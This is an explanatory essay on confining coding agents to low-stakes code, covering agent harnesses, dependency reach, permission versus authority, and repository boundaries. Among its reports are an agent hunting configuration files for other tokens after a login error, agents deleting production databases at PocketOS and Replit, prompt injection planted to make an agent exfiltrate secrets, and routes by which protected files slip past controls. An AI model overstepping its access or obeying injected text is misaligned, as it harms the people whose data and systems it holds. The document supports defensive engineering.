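# Containing the Blast Radius of Coding Agents Across Repository and Permission Boundaries

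## Coding agents and the case for confining them to low-stakes code

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Companies use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests, update documentation and propose changes to their products. An agent that can run commands can also delete data, disclose secrets or break a running service. The blast radius of an agent session is everything the session could damage or disclose.

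Many organizations try to keep the blast radius small by keeping agents on low-stakes code. This means code whose failure or compromise would cause little harm, counting everything that depends on it. Take a company that maintains four pieces of software:

- a public documentation site
- an internal dashboard, where staff look up sales figures
- a logging library, which the dashboard and the payment service share and use to record events
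- a payment service, which charges customers' cards.

The company wants agents to work on the documentation site and the dashboard, and to stay away from the other two.

### How a coding agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line:

1. The program around the model assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working directory, and the user's request.
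2. The model answers either with a final message or with a request for a tool, such as running a command.
3. If the model asks for a tool, the program runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The agent adds each result to the prompt that contains the user's request, so the model bases its next action on both the request and what the agent has read since.

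The harness is the program around the model that supplies the agent's tools, context, permissions and isolation. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines of code. The model's one tool is a command line, and the only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex, at the other extreme, has rules about commands, a second model that reviews requests, and a sandbox (an operating-system boundary that limits the files and network a process can use). *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) also counts sandboxes and permission boundaries as parts of the harness. Two agents that use the same model can therefore have very different powers.

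Coding agents often have broad powers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command the user could run in the same terminal, read the project's files, and use any outside services the user has connected. It takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but it takes no snapshots of remote databases or deployments.

### What a software project consists of

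Confinement depends on how the pieces of a project connect, so a few terms are necessary.

- Repository: a store of a project's files and their history. Developers work on a branch, which is a separate line of changes, and save their work there as commits. They then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version.
- Dependency: code that a project needs in order to build or run, and that usually lives somewhere else. The logging library is a dependency of the dashboard. Most projects also install dozens or hundreds of packages from strangers.
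- CI pipeline (CI stands for continuous integration): the automated jobs that build, test and release code after someone proposes or merges a change.
- Token: a credential that lets its holder act on a service such as GitHub, which hosts repositories, or a cloud account. The service checks the token and has no other way of knowing who is using it.
- MCP server: a program that offers an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support it. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox does not cover these tools, and each server has to enforce its own limits.
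- Instruction file: a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a harness loads to tell the agent how to work in a repository. It typically explains how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. GitHub lists five kinds that its own agent recognizes.

### A routine task from request to merge

Suppose a customer complains that the code samples on a company's documentation site run off the edge of a phone screen. The company gives the job to Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. The sequence below draws on GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* and Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, but the details about the company are hypothetical.

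1. A technical writer pastes the complaint into an issue (an entry in the repository's list of tasks) and assigns it to Copilot. *Outside material: the customer's words, which are now part of the agent's assignment.*
2. The agent creates a branch, opens a draft pull request and starts a session in a temporary environment. *Credential: a token that lets the agent write to this repository.*
3. The harness loads the instruction files, and the agent searches the code. Through an MCP server that GitHub switches on by default, it can also look up old issues and pull requests. *Outside material: anything that customers or contributors wrote there. Credential: the server's access to GitHub.*
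4. The agent installs the site's dependencies. It finds them by trial and error unless the team has written a setup file. *Outside material: the packages, their documentation and the messages they print. Credential: a token for the package store, if the company keeps a private one.*
5. The agent edits the style sheet, builds the site, runs the tests and reads the results. *Outside material: the output of every program it runs, and any web page it opens.*
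6. The agent pushes its commits. A developer asks for a change in a comment, and the agent makes it. Copilot answers only comments from people who have write access to the repository. *Outside material: the comment, and anything the developer quotes in it. Credential: the repository token again.*
7. The developer approves and merges the pull request, and the CI pipeline publishes the new site. *Credential: the pipeline's deployment token. The agent never holds it, but the job that does hold it is now building code that the agent wrote.*

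The writer made one decision here and the agent made most of the rest, which is normal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

In each run, GitHub lets this agent change only the repository that the user named, on one branch and with one pull request, and it ends the session after 59 minutes at the latest. An agent on a developer's laptop, by contrast, works among the developer's own files and may find the developer's tokens.

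### Four causes of harmful actions

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first problem is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work, without asking for help.

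An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In April 2026, a coding agent made such an error at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. While working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, the agent deleted the production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The boundary between staging and production had failed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the access tokens carried broad permissions across both environments, and that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data.

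Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a file or other material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For instance, an attacker might plant a sentence in a file telling the agent to send the project's secrets to an outside address. Google searched for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found examples ranging from pranks to attempted data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

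The last cause is a misaligned model, typically one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic did not see this in practice when it drew up the list. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it called some of Claude's actions misaligned but stressed that the models never departed from their assigned exercises.

These categories partly overlap. An agent that runs a database change against production may have been overeager, mistaken or both, and the log of its actions will look much the same. The programmer Simon Willison uses two broader categories, accidental damage and prompt injection, and worries more about the second. Unlike accidental damage, prompt injection involves an attacker, who can choose the target and try again.

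### Why organizations confine agents

Confinement is attractive because nobody has to predict which of the four causes will lead to a failure. In a May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Keeping agents on low-stakes code is an attempt to cap that damage directly.

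In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. GitHub suggests starting Copilot on bugs, test coverage and documentation. It says developers may prefer to keep some tasks for themselves, such as production-critical problems, incident response, and work involving security or personal information.

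Engineers seem to develop similar habits without being told to. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, they said they tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or low-stakes, such as "throwaway debug or research code". Such work was common, and respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including small tools, dashboards and documentation. The survey dates from August 2025, and some respondents already said that the line between what they delegated and what they kept was shifting.

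In a talk on agent-written code in production, transcribed in Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*, an Anthropic researcher framed this habit in terms of code structure. The researcher advised letting agents work freely on "leaf nodes", the parts of a system that nothing else depends on, and keeping the core architecture for engineers who understand it in depth. The main concern was technical debt, meaning poor design that makes later changes harder, which doesn't spread to the rest of the system when it is confined to a leaf node.

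These recommendations have different aims, and it matters which one a company has in mind. Giving agents work that is easy to check saves reviewers time, while giving them code that nothing else depends on limits the spread of bad design. Neither property determines what an agent could do with its commands and tokens while it works, which is the main security question.

### The five premises

GitHub lets repository owners opt their repositories out of Copilot cloud agent. The company could therefore keep its four projects in separate repositories, enable the agent for the documentation site and the dashboard, and opt out the logging library and the payment service. If it concludes that the payment service is now safe from agents, it is relying on all five of the following premises.

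1. *Code can be sorted by stakes in advance.* Before any agent starts work, someone at the company can look at the dashboard and judge correctly that the worst outcome would be tolerable. The judgement has to take in the agent's reach, which is everything its permitted actions can affect, including indirectly through other programs and people.

2. *A repository or directory line can separate the agent's work from the rest.* Once the company has sorted its code, it can draw a boundary that matches the sorting. The low-stakes projects fall on one side and the payment service on the other, and the tools that developers use every day respect the boundary.

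3. *Files inside the line do not govern what happens outside it.* The agent may edit anything in the documentation repository, including build settings and instruction files. The company assumes that these files affect the documentation site and nothing else.

4. *Text the agent reads does not widen what it does.* Customer complaints, package documentation and web pages will all pass through the agent's prompt. They may make its work better or worse. The company assumes that they will not lead it to take up tasks that nobody at the company gave it. Prompt injection is the cause of harm that bears most directly on this premise.

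5. *Technical and human controls hold the agent to its permissions.* A permission is an action that the agent may take directly, such as pushing to a branch of the documentation repository. The company counts on sandboxes and narrow tokens to block everything else, on a person or a reviewer model to refuse risky actions, and on the developer who reads each pull request to notice whatever got past them.

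## What blast radius and low-stakes code mean

To sort its code by stakes, as the first premise requires, the company has to estimate the blast radius of an agent session. This can include files, services, data, accounts and other people's software. It is easy to confuse with four other properties:

- Permission covers only the agent's direct actions, while the blast radius also includes their indirect effects.
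- Probability of failure is how likely the session is to go wrong. A more reliable model lowers the probability and leaves the blast radius as it was.
- Severity is how much harm the damage to one item would cause. An outage of the dashboard annoys the sales staff, while an outage of the payment service stops the company's income.
- Reversibility is whether the company can undo the damage, and how fast. It can restore a deleted page from the repository's history, but it cannot take back a leaked customer list.

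Permissions alone do not show how much is at stake. *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's credentials gave it access to production, so the access controls did not block it. Replit later began separating development and production databases automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

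The probability of a fault also needs to be treated separately from its blast radius. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* covers 500,000 commits to one of the company's monorepos (single repositories that hold many of an organization's projects). About 1.4% of the commits affected more than 100 services, and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. A fault in one of these commits can spread much further, though Uber does not regard the commits as riskier in themselves.

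Studies of the quality of agents' code mostly measure how likely the code is to have problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in popular repositories. Security smells, which are patterns that often point to a weakness, were no more common in the agents' pull requests than in the human ones, possibly because people gave the agents bounded, well-specified tasks. Such results can help a company choose an agent, but they do not measure what a bad pull request would affect.

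### Permission and reach

An agent with few permissions can still have a large blast radius. Miller (2006) explains this in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on programming and access control, by distinguishing permission from authority. Permissions determine what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs it is allowed to interact with.

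Miller illustrates this with two users and a password file:

1. Bob has no permission to write to the file.
2. Bob has permission to talk to Alice.
3. Alice has permission to write to the file, and she writes whatever text Bob asks her to.

Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. A list of his permissions would not show this authority, because it also depends on how Alice behaves.

For a coding agent, the CI pipeline often has Alice's role. The agent that works on the documentation site cannot publish anything directly, but it can push commits, and the pipeline publishes whatever a developer merges. The agent's reach is its authority in Miller's sense. Its blast radius is the part of that reach where a bad session could do damage or disclose something.

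Nobody can calculate a program's eventual authority exactly in practice, since it depends on how all the programs along the way will behave. Miller describes two estimates that err on the safe side:

- The topology-based bound uses only the arrangement of permissions, and assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can. It is easy to calculate and misses no path that the permissions allow. It also rejects many arrangements that are in fact acceptable.
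- The behaviour-based bound takes into account what some of the programs do, for example that Alice refuses certain requests. It gives fewer false alarms, but it is only correct if those programs behave as expected. Miller uses the term "reliance set" for the things whose correct behaviour a program depends on.

The eventual authority always lies within the behaviour-based bound, which lies within the topology-based bound. Checking current permissions is simpler than using either bound, but Miller classes it as unsafe because it misses indirect access. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these bounds.

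The distinction also affects the rule of least privilege, which is usually taken to mean that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Miller notes that the rule could equally mean the least authority, and that the difference is enormous. A company could give its agent a single narrow permission and still leave it with broad authority.

### Counting reach in a dependency graph

A company can calculate a topology-based bound for its own code with ordinary graph reachability. It draws each component as a point, and draws an arrow from A to B wherever a change to A can affect B. If B imports A, the arrow runs from A to B. The count then takes three steps:

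1. Start with the components that the agent may edit.
2. Add every component that an arrow leads to from the current set.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

Many build tools already hold most of this graph, because they use it to work out what to rebuild after a change. In the query language of the build tool Bazel, for instance, the operator "rdeps" returns everything that depends on a given component, directly or indirectly. A limit of one step returns only the direct dependents. Anyone who uses such a query to sort code by stakes should know that:

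- it searches only the code the user specifies, so it will not find dependents anywhere else
- it can return too much, because the result has to hold for every configuration of the build
- Bazel's ordinary dependency graph leaves out the build files that define each component, and separate operators cover those.

#### Example: the company's 13 components

Suppose the company's four projects consist of 13 components.

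| Project | Components |
|---|---|
| Documentation site | pages, code samples, site builder |
| Dashboard | dashboard app, chart module, currency formatter |
| Logging library | logger |
| Payment service | checkout, receipt writer, refund job, fraud report, sales export, card vault |

The agent may edit the documentation site and the dashboard. The following connections exist between the projects:

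- The receipt writer imports the dashboard's currency formatter, because a developer did not want to write the same code twice.
- Checkout and the refund job both use the receipt writer.
- The dashboard app, checkout and the fraud report use the logger.
- The dashboard project contains a build template, a reusable file of build instructions, and the logging library uses it too.
- The token that deploys the dashboard can also deploy the sales export, which supplies the dashboard's figures.

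| Step | Components added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Components the agent may edit | three in the documentation site, three in the dashboard | 6 |
| Direct dependents | receipt writer | 7 |
| Indirect dependents | checkout, refund job | 9 |
| Shared build template | logger | 10 |
| Dependents of the logger | fraud report | 11 |
| Shared deployment token | sales export | 12 |

The agent is allowed to edit six components but can reach twelve. Only the card vault is out of reach, because it has its own build and token and uses no code from the other components. The company had meant to keep agents away from the payment service, but the agent can reach five of that service's six components.

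A query for code dependencies would have found only nine. Finding the other three requires checking the pipelines and tokens as well. The build template extends the reach only because the agent may edit it, and the token extends it because the dashboard's pipeline runs code that the agent wrote.

The count does not measure severity. A fault in the currency formatter could print the wrong amount on a receipt but would not by itself charge anybody's card. Misuse of the deployment token could replace the entire sales export. The company still has to judge what could happen to each of the twelve components.

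The count also goes out of date. The currency formatter was a harmless part of the dashboard until a payment developer imported it, and that developer had no particular reason to tell the dashboard team. Sorting code in advance therefore works only if the company repeats the count whenever dependencies, templates or tokens change.

### Dependency reach in public packages

Public package registries publish their dependency data, so researchers can measure how reach varies across very many packages. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the main JavaScript registry, in *Small World with High Risks*. They defined a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

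The study's dependency graph for April 2018 had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million dependencies. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Only about 24,500 packages, fewer than 4%, reached ten or more others, so the average reach of about 230 is a poor guide to a typical package. That average also seems inconsistent with the study's finding that an average package depends on about 80 others, since the two averages should be equal by the study's own definitions.

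In *Original Sin of npm*, a more recent study, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration. They analysed 1,077,946 packages from a random sample of npm packages listed in 2023, building the full dependency network of each. In 21.6% of cases, the network contained at least one known vulnerability. A single vulnerability affected 24,882 packages, and 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of all the instances they found.

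*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) models how better or worse upkeep of one package on PyPI, Python's package registry, spreads to the packages that depend on it. Of the 718,750 packages studied, 0.1%, or roughly 720, accounted for about 80% of the modelled impact. The model covers maintenance and does not estimate the damage from an attack. Download counts were only loosely related to structural importance (a rank correlation of 0.31), so sorting code by how well known it is can miss structurally important packages.

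Other figures describe the opposite direction, namely how many packages a project pulls in:

- Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 500 popular projects in ten ecosystems. Java projects on Maven Central declared 5.4 dependencies on average and pulled in another 74.9. For PyPI, the averages were 4.2 and 6.1.
- *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies for 378,573 PyPI packages. It counts a package again each time it appears in the tree, and its sample is much broader than Arafat's, so the two PyPI figures are not comparable.

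These figures show how much outside code a project relies on. They matter if an agent updates the documentation site's dependencies, but they do not measure what the agent can affect.

Company code can be just as uneven. In an earlier post about its deployment system, Uber (2024) wrote that a single commit could affect almost 3,000 services, although most commits affect only a few. This partly supports the first premise, because if most components have little reach, there is plenty of work to give to agents. But the few components with a very large reach are hard to recognize because they may look ordinary.

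### Leaf code and risk tiers

Limiting agents to leaf nodes is one way to do the sorting. Erik Schluntz, the Anthropic researcher who advised engineers to let agents work freely on leaf nodes, has described a case at the company. According to BestHub's *Mastering Vibe Coding*, a second-hand summary, Anthropic merged a 22,000-line change, written mostly by Claude, into a production codebase for reinforcement learning. The engineers kept the changes to leaf nodes, but they also spent days on planning and reviewed the core areas by hand, so the case does not show that staying on leaf nodes would have been enough.

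Leaf code has no dependents, so a reverse-dependency query can identify it. The rule restricting agents to leaf code was originally meant to stop poor design from spreading, and it suits that purpose much better than limiting a blast radius. In the example above, nothing imports checkout, the refund job or the fraud report, so all three are leaves. An agent following the rule could edit the part of the payment service that charges customers, although it would rightly be kept away from the currency formatter.

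Uber ranks its services from tier 0 (most critical) to tier 5 (least critical). When a commit affects many services, the deployment system can begin with the least critical tier and move up only after enough deployments have succeeded. If too many fail, the system blocks the commit and notifies its author. Uber aimed to unblock every tier within 24 hours, because longer delays held up other work.

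This arrangement has an advantage over the leaf rule because it accounts for the services a change affects, wherever the edited code is. But it depends on faults causing crashes or alerts during deployment, and a change that quietly copies customer data might cause neither.

*Assay* (2026), a research design for AI-assisted software delivery, sets the required checks according to blast radius and risk. Each module gets a risk score between 0 and 1:

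risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, fan-in ÷ 10)

Fan-in is a count of incoming dependencies, here the number of modules that use this one. If the currency formatter had two commits in the last 90 days and two modules that import it, its score would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The required checks then depend on how many modules are in the blast radius, what share of the codebase they make up, and the highest risk score among them:

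- Level 0: the changed modules pass their tests.
- Level 1: every module in the blast radius passes its tests.
- Level 2: the changed modules also pass a style check and a scan for secrets, and the design asks for an adversarial review.
- Level 3: a person also approves.

*Assay* claims only that these rules are explicit, take few resources to apply, and are stricter for larger or riskier changes. Whether the thresholds are right is an open question.

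### Three hard cases

#### A test fixture

A test fixture can be a file of sample data for automated tests, such as a list of made-up payments with the correct totals. It looks like low-stakes code because the software that customers use never loads it, but the company uses the tests to help decide which changes to release. If an agent puts a wrong total in the fixture, a faulty version of the payment service may pass the tests.

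Zimmermann and colleagues normally left development dependencies out of their analysis. These are tools that a package's developers use but its users do not install. In 2018 an attacker published a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a tool that checks code for errors. To estimate how far the malicious version could have spread, they had to include direct development dependencies, and found that it could have reached more than 100,000 packages.

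#### A documentation build

No other project imports the documentation site, and developers can fix a broken page quickly. But the site's build runs programs in the CI pipeline, which holds a token. If that token can also deploy other projects, the build can affect all of them. Customers may also copy the code samples into their own software, and the company has no dependency graph that covers those copies. The site can be low-stakes if its pipeline has its own narrow token and somebody checks the samples, but the company cannot confirm those conditions from the source files alone.

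#### A script that an administrator runs

Suppose the dashboard project also contains a short script that removes the accounts of former employees. It has had one commit in the last 90 days and nothing imports it, so its *Assay* score is 0.025. An administrator runs it once a month with rights over every account in the company.

*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, describes the same problem with an everyday command for copying files. The command needs only the two files the user names, but to open them it has to run with all the user's rights over the file system. The script likewise runs with all the administrator's rights. If an agent can edit the script and the administrator runs the new version without reading it, the agent can change anything the administrator can. A staged rollout would not help, since nobody deploys the script as a service.

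All three cases would look safe if the company judged them by import counts. To classify them correctly, it has to find out who or what runs the code, with which permissions, and what people do with the results.

### Whether review and tests reduce the reach

A developer at the company could object that a reach of twelve components is misleading, because a bad edit to the currency formatter changes receipts only if a reviewer approves it, the tests pass and the payment service installs the new version. On this view, the graph shows the paths a bad edit could take, and most of those paths include a check.

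Research on vulnerabilities supports part of the objection. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) looked at 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version of another package. Only 312 of them, about 8%, could reach the vulnerable code from their own. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) likewise found that tracing individual calls corrects the overestimate from counting whole packages. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their own counts may be too high for this reason.

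These corrections apply to accidental flaws, which do harm only if a program runs the faulty code. Malicious code can sometimes do harm earlier, during installation. In npm as Zimmermann and colleagues described it, a package could run its own scripts at that point with the user's rights. The larger count is therefore safer to use when the concern is prompt injection or an attacker.

The company can take review and tests into account, as Miller's behaviour-based bound does. But it then relies on them as part of the boundary, so it has to check that they exist on each path and would catch the kind of fault in question.

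A project can have a review process and still merge changes to its own pipeline without review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) covers 26,999 merged pull requests from two datasets, all from public repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, such as CI pipelines. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these, depending on the dataset, merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. The pull requests date from June and July 2025, and the larger dataset lacks most of those from Claude Code, so the figures may not describe a company's private repositories today.

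Averages can also hide large differences. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that some agent pull requests pass with almost no review while others wait for it, and that the repository helps predict which will happen. A company should therefore check the actual review practice in each repository its agents may edit.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), careful reviewers easily spot local errors but struggle to predict side effects on distant modules. For example, someone on the dashboard team might approve a new rounding rule because it makes the charts easier to read, without knowing that customers' receipts use the same code.

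Tests can cover some of that gap, but they become harder to run as a change affects more code. *Large-Scale Changes*, an O'Reilly chapter about practice at Google, explains that the company stopped making sweeping changes in a single step partly because it was difficult to run all the affected tests.

The company could require the payment service to stay on a fixed version of the currency formatter until a payment developer has reviewed the new version and run the receipt tests. The company could then count that check as part of the boundary. If the payment service installs new versions automatically, only the dashboard team's reviewer sees the change before it reaches the payment service.

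## Monorepos, polyrepos and the repository as a boundary

The second premise is that a line between repositories or directories can separate the agent's work from the rest. The company could give each of its four projects its own repository (a polyrepo) or keep all four as directories of a monorepo. A line between two projects can limit four things:

- who can read the code
- who can change it
- which pipelines run when it changes
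- which secrets those pipelines hold.

A GitHub repository has its own settings for all four, while a directory inside a repository has far fewer. The choice between a monorepo and polyrepos also affects the company's plan to opt the payment service out of Copilot cloud agent. The opt-out covers a whole repository, so with a monorepo the company would have to allow the agent on all of its code or none of it.

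### Who can read the code

In a polyrepo, the company can set permissions for each repository, which *Exploring repository architecture strategy* (Hiller, 2024) lists among the layout's advantages. If the token covers only the documentation site, GitHub will refuse the agent's requests for the private payment code. The agent can still read other people's text, though, because credentials limited to chosen repositories do not limit access to public ones, as *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* (Haulos) notes.

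Separate repositories also give little protection if one credential gives access to all of them. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes how attackers used a malicious editor extension to steal credentials from a GitHub employee's device, then cloned about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. The attack did not depend on a coding agent, but an agent with the same credentials could have read those repositories too.

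In a monorepo on GitHub, anyone who can read the documentation directory can also read the payment directory, because GitHub grants read access to the whole repository. An ordinary clone copies every project and its history to the local machine.

Sparse checkout, a Git feature that puts only selected directories in the working folder, hides the rest of the repository from an agent without blocking access to it. An agent that searches the folder will not come across the payment code by chance, and is less likely to edit it by mistake. But in an ordinary clone, Git still stores the hidden files in its own data and can retrieve them. A partial clone can leave out their contents, but Git then downloads them on request with the same credentials.

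An agent may not need a local copy to read code. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the tools in its agent workflows can read files and search code in repositories without checking them out, if the token allows it. To withhold the payment code, the company must therefore give the agent a copy that excludes those files and their history, and must not give it any credential that could fetch them.

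### Who can change the code

GitHub offers two controls that can give a monorepo directory something like its own write permission:

- A code-owners file assigns paths to people or teams. When a pull request changes one of those paths, GitHub asks the owner for a review.
- Branch protection sets conditions for changing a particular branch. It can block direct pushes, and it can require passing tests and approval from the code owners.

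If the company uses both on its main branch, an agent cannot merge a change to the payment directory without the payment team's approval. GitHub's *Monorepos* recommends precise permissions that let only the appropriate teams modify high-impact areas or workflows. GitHub's guidance on polyrepos (2026) adds that organizations should enforce code-owner rules for automation too.

These controls apply when somebody tries to merge a change, so they don't limit what an agent can read. An agent can read the whole payment directory without opening a pull request, so the code owner has nothing to review. An agent with write access can also push changes to an unprotected branch. Depending on the settings, a pipeline may run that code before any owner has seen it.

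In a polyrepo, the company can deny the agent write access to the payment repository, but it still needs branch protection for the repositories where the agent works.

### Which pipelines run and which secrets they hold

On GitHub, each pull request and workflow (GitHub's term for a CI pipeline) belongs to a single repository. A change in the documentation site's repository therefore starts only that repository's workflows, unless the company has connected them to those in other repositories.

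Many companies connect their repositories because maintaining the same build instructions in dozens of places is tedious. GitHub recommends keeping shared workflows in a central repository with required reviews and strict permissions. It advises most organizations to refer to a workflow by its major version so that fixes arrive automatically, but a fault would arrive the same way. Pinning an exact version prevents this, but somebody then has to update every project by hand.

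If the company put the dashboard and the logging library in separate repositories, their shared build template would still connect them. The company would have to move the template somewhere the agent cannot edit, or give the logging library its own.

In a monorepo, a company can set a workflow to run only when files in a particular directory change. This saves computing time but doesn't limit what the workflow can do once it starts. For example, a workflow that runs only when documentation changes can usually still read the whole repository.

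Secrets are easier to separate. GitHub can store a secret for one repository, for several repositories in an organization, or for an environment, which is a deployment target such as production. In a monorepo, any workflow, including the documentation build, can request a secret stored for the repository. The company can instead put the payment service's deployment token in a separate environment and restrict that environment to protected branches or require a person's approval.

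A polyrepo separates secrets by default, although repositories can still share an organization-wide secret. Neither a polyrepo nor a monorepo restricts the dashboard's deployment token to the dashboard, because the deployment service also accepts the token for the sales export, regardless of where the company stores it.

### Restricted directories at Google

Companies that build their own version-control systems can restrict reading inside a monorepo. Google's system, Piper, had access lists for individual files, according to a 2016 article by Potvin and Levenberg in *Communications of the ACM*. Google used these lists to protect important configuration files and business-critical algorithms, but more than 99% of files were visible to all its full-time engineers. Piper also logged reads, so if someone committed sensitive data by mistake, administrators could check who had opened it.

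The article predates coding agents and its figures come from 2015, so it may not describe Google's current rules. Its default of near-universal read access suited readers who were employees, but an agent may read the same files while processing text from outsiders.

Git has no equivalent of Piper's access lists, though some other systems, such as Perforce and Subversion, can restrict reading by path. A company on GitHub normally has to move restricted code into a separate repository. It can also maintain a filtered copy for other readers. Google publishes Copybara, a tool that copies and transforms code between repositories, such as a confidential one and a public one.

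### Withholding files that the build needs

Withholding code from an agent is harder when the agent has to build a program that contains it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case from the University of Iowa. Claude Code edits a fluid simulation program, builds it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the source files contain unpublished research or models licensed from others. The compiler has to read these files, but the agent should not, because whatever the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

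Roy used four mechanisms:

- a container, which determines the files and user account available to the agent
- permission rules, which block tool calls that match certain commands or paths
- a sandbox, which blocks access to certain paths by the commands the agent runs
- an instruction file, which can state the rule in full but cannot enforce it.

The container, permission rules and sandbox cannot give the compiler and the agent different access to a file, because the agent starts the compiler itself and both run under the same user account.

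Roy then listed fifteen routes by which the protected text could reach the agent:

| Coverage in Roy's set-up | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five open routes are a build recipe, an MCP server, a script the harness runs automatically, the compiler's ability to print source text, and the repository's history. The history is open, and sparse checkout hides so little, because Git can supply a file's contents without anyone opening the file at its usual path.

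One person made the classification, largely from documentation and reasoning. Roy saw the controls refuse two of the routes in practice and did not run the other thirteen. The counts therefore show the gaps in one configuration and cannot estimate how often a read would succeed.

A list of forbidden commands also took a lot of upkeep. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 distinct commands to 145. The last revision corrected an oversight and added no new commands. Fifteen commands had been blocked for a protected directory but not for a protected file.

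#### The record of denials

Roy also counted 64 refused commands over seven weeks of ordinary research in June and July 2026:

| Reason for the refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Another confinement limit, such as the one remote directory the agent may use | 28 |
| A rule against destructive commands | 26 |
| A deliberate test of a limit | 5 |
| A protected file or directory | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

In 54 cases, the agent chained several commands together and only one was forbidden, so the harness refused the harmless commands too. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files.

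The count of four refusals involving protected material is a lower bound, because Roy assigned a case to that category only if no other applied, and the record omits refusals by the agent's built-in file tools. More importantly, the record cannot show that the files stayed secret, because a read through one of the five open routes would not have caused a refusal.

#### Alternatives

Roy considers putting the protected files under a second user account, which would build the program at the agent's request and return a filtered reply. The agent needs the build's error messages, which can quote protected lines, and would lose them if the reply contained only a pass or fail result. Roy thinks the arrangement suits files that rarely change. The current set-up still lets the agent see the error messages, and Roy has not closed the compiler route to the protected files.

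An administrator who controls the operating system has stronger options, such as kernel rules that give the compiler and the agent different rights. Such rules still would not limit what the compiler prints for the agent to read.

Product settings for excluding files also have gaps. According to GitHub's documentation, cited by Roy, content exclusion does not work in Copilot CLI or in the agent mode of Copilot Chat in code editors. Cursor's ignore file does not restrict its agent's terminal or MCP tools.

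The company could avoid much of this trouble if its agents needed only a compiled version of the withheld code. Compiled programs still contain constants and often function names, so this would reduce disclosure but not eliminate it.

### The pull towards wider access

Narrow access makes some tasks harder. Suppose the company wants to change the format of its log entries. In a monorepo, one pull request can update the logging library, the dashboard and the payment service, and one set of tests can cover the result. In a polyrepo, the change needs three pull requests, and GitHub has no built-in way to treat them as one. An agent that can read only the logging library's repository cannot check which programs still depend on the old format.

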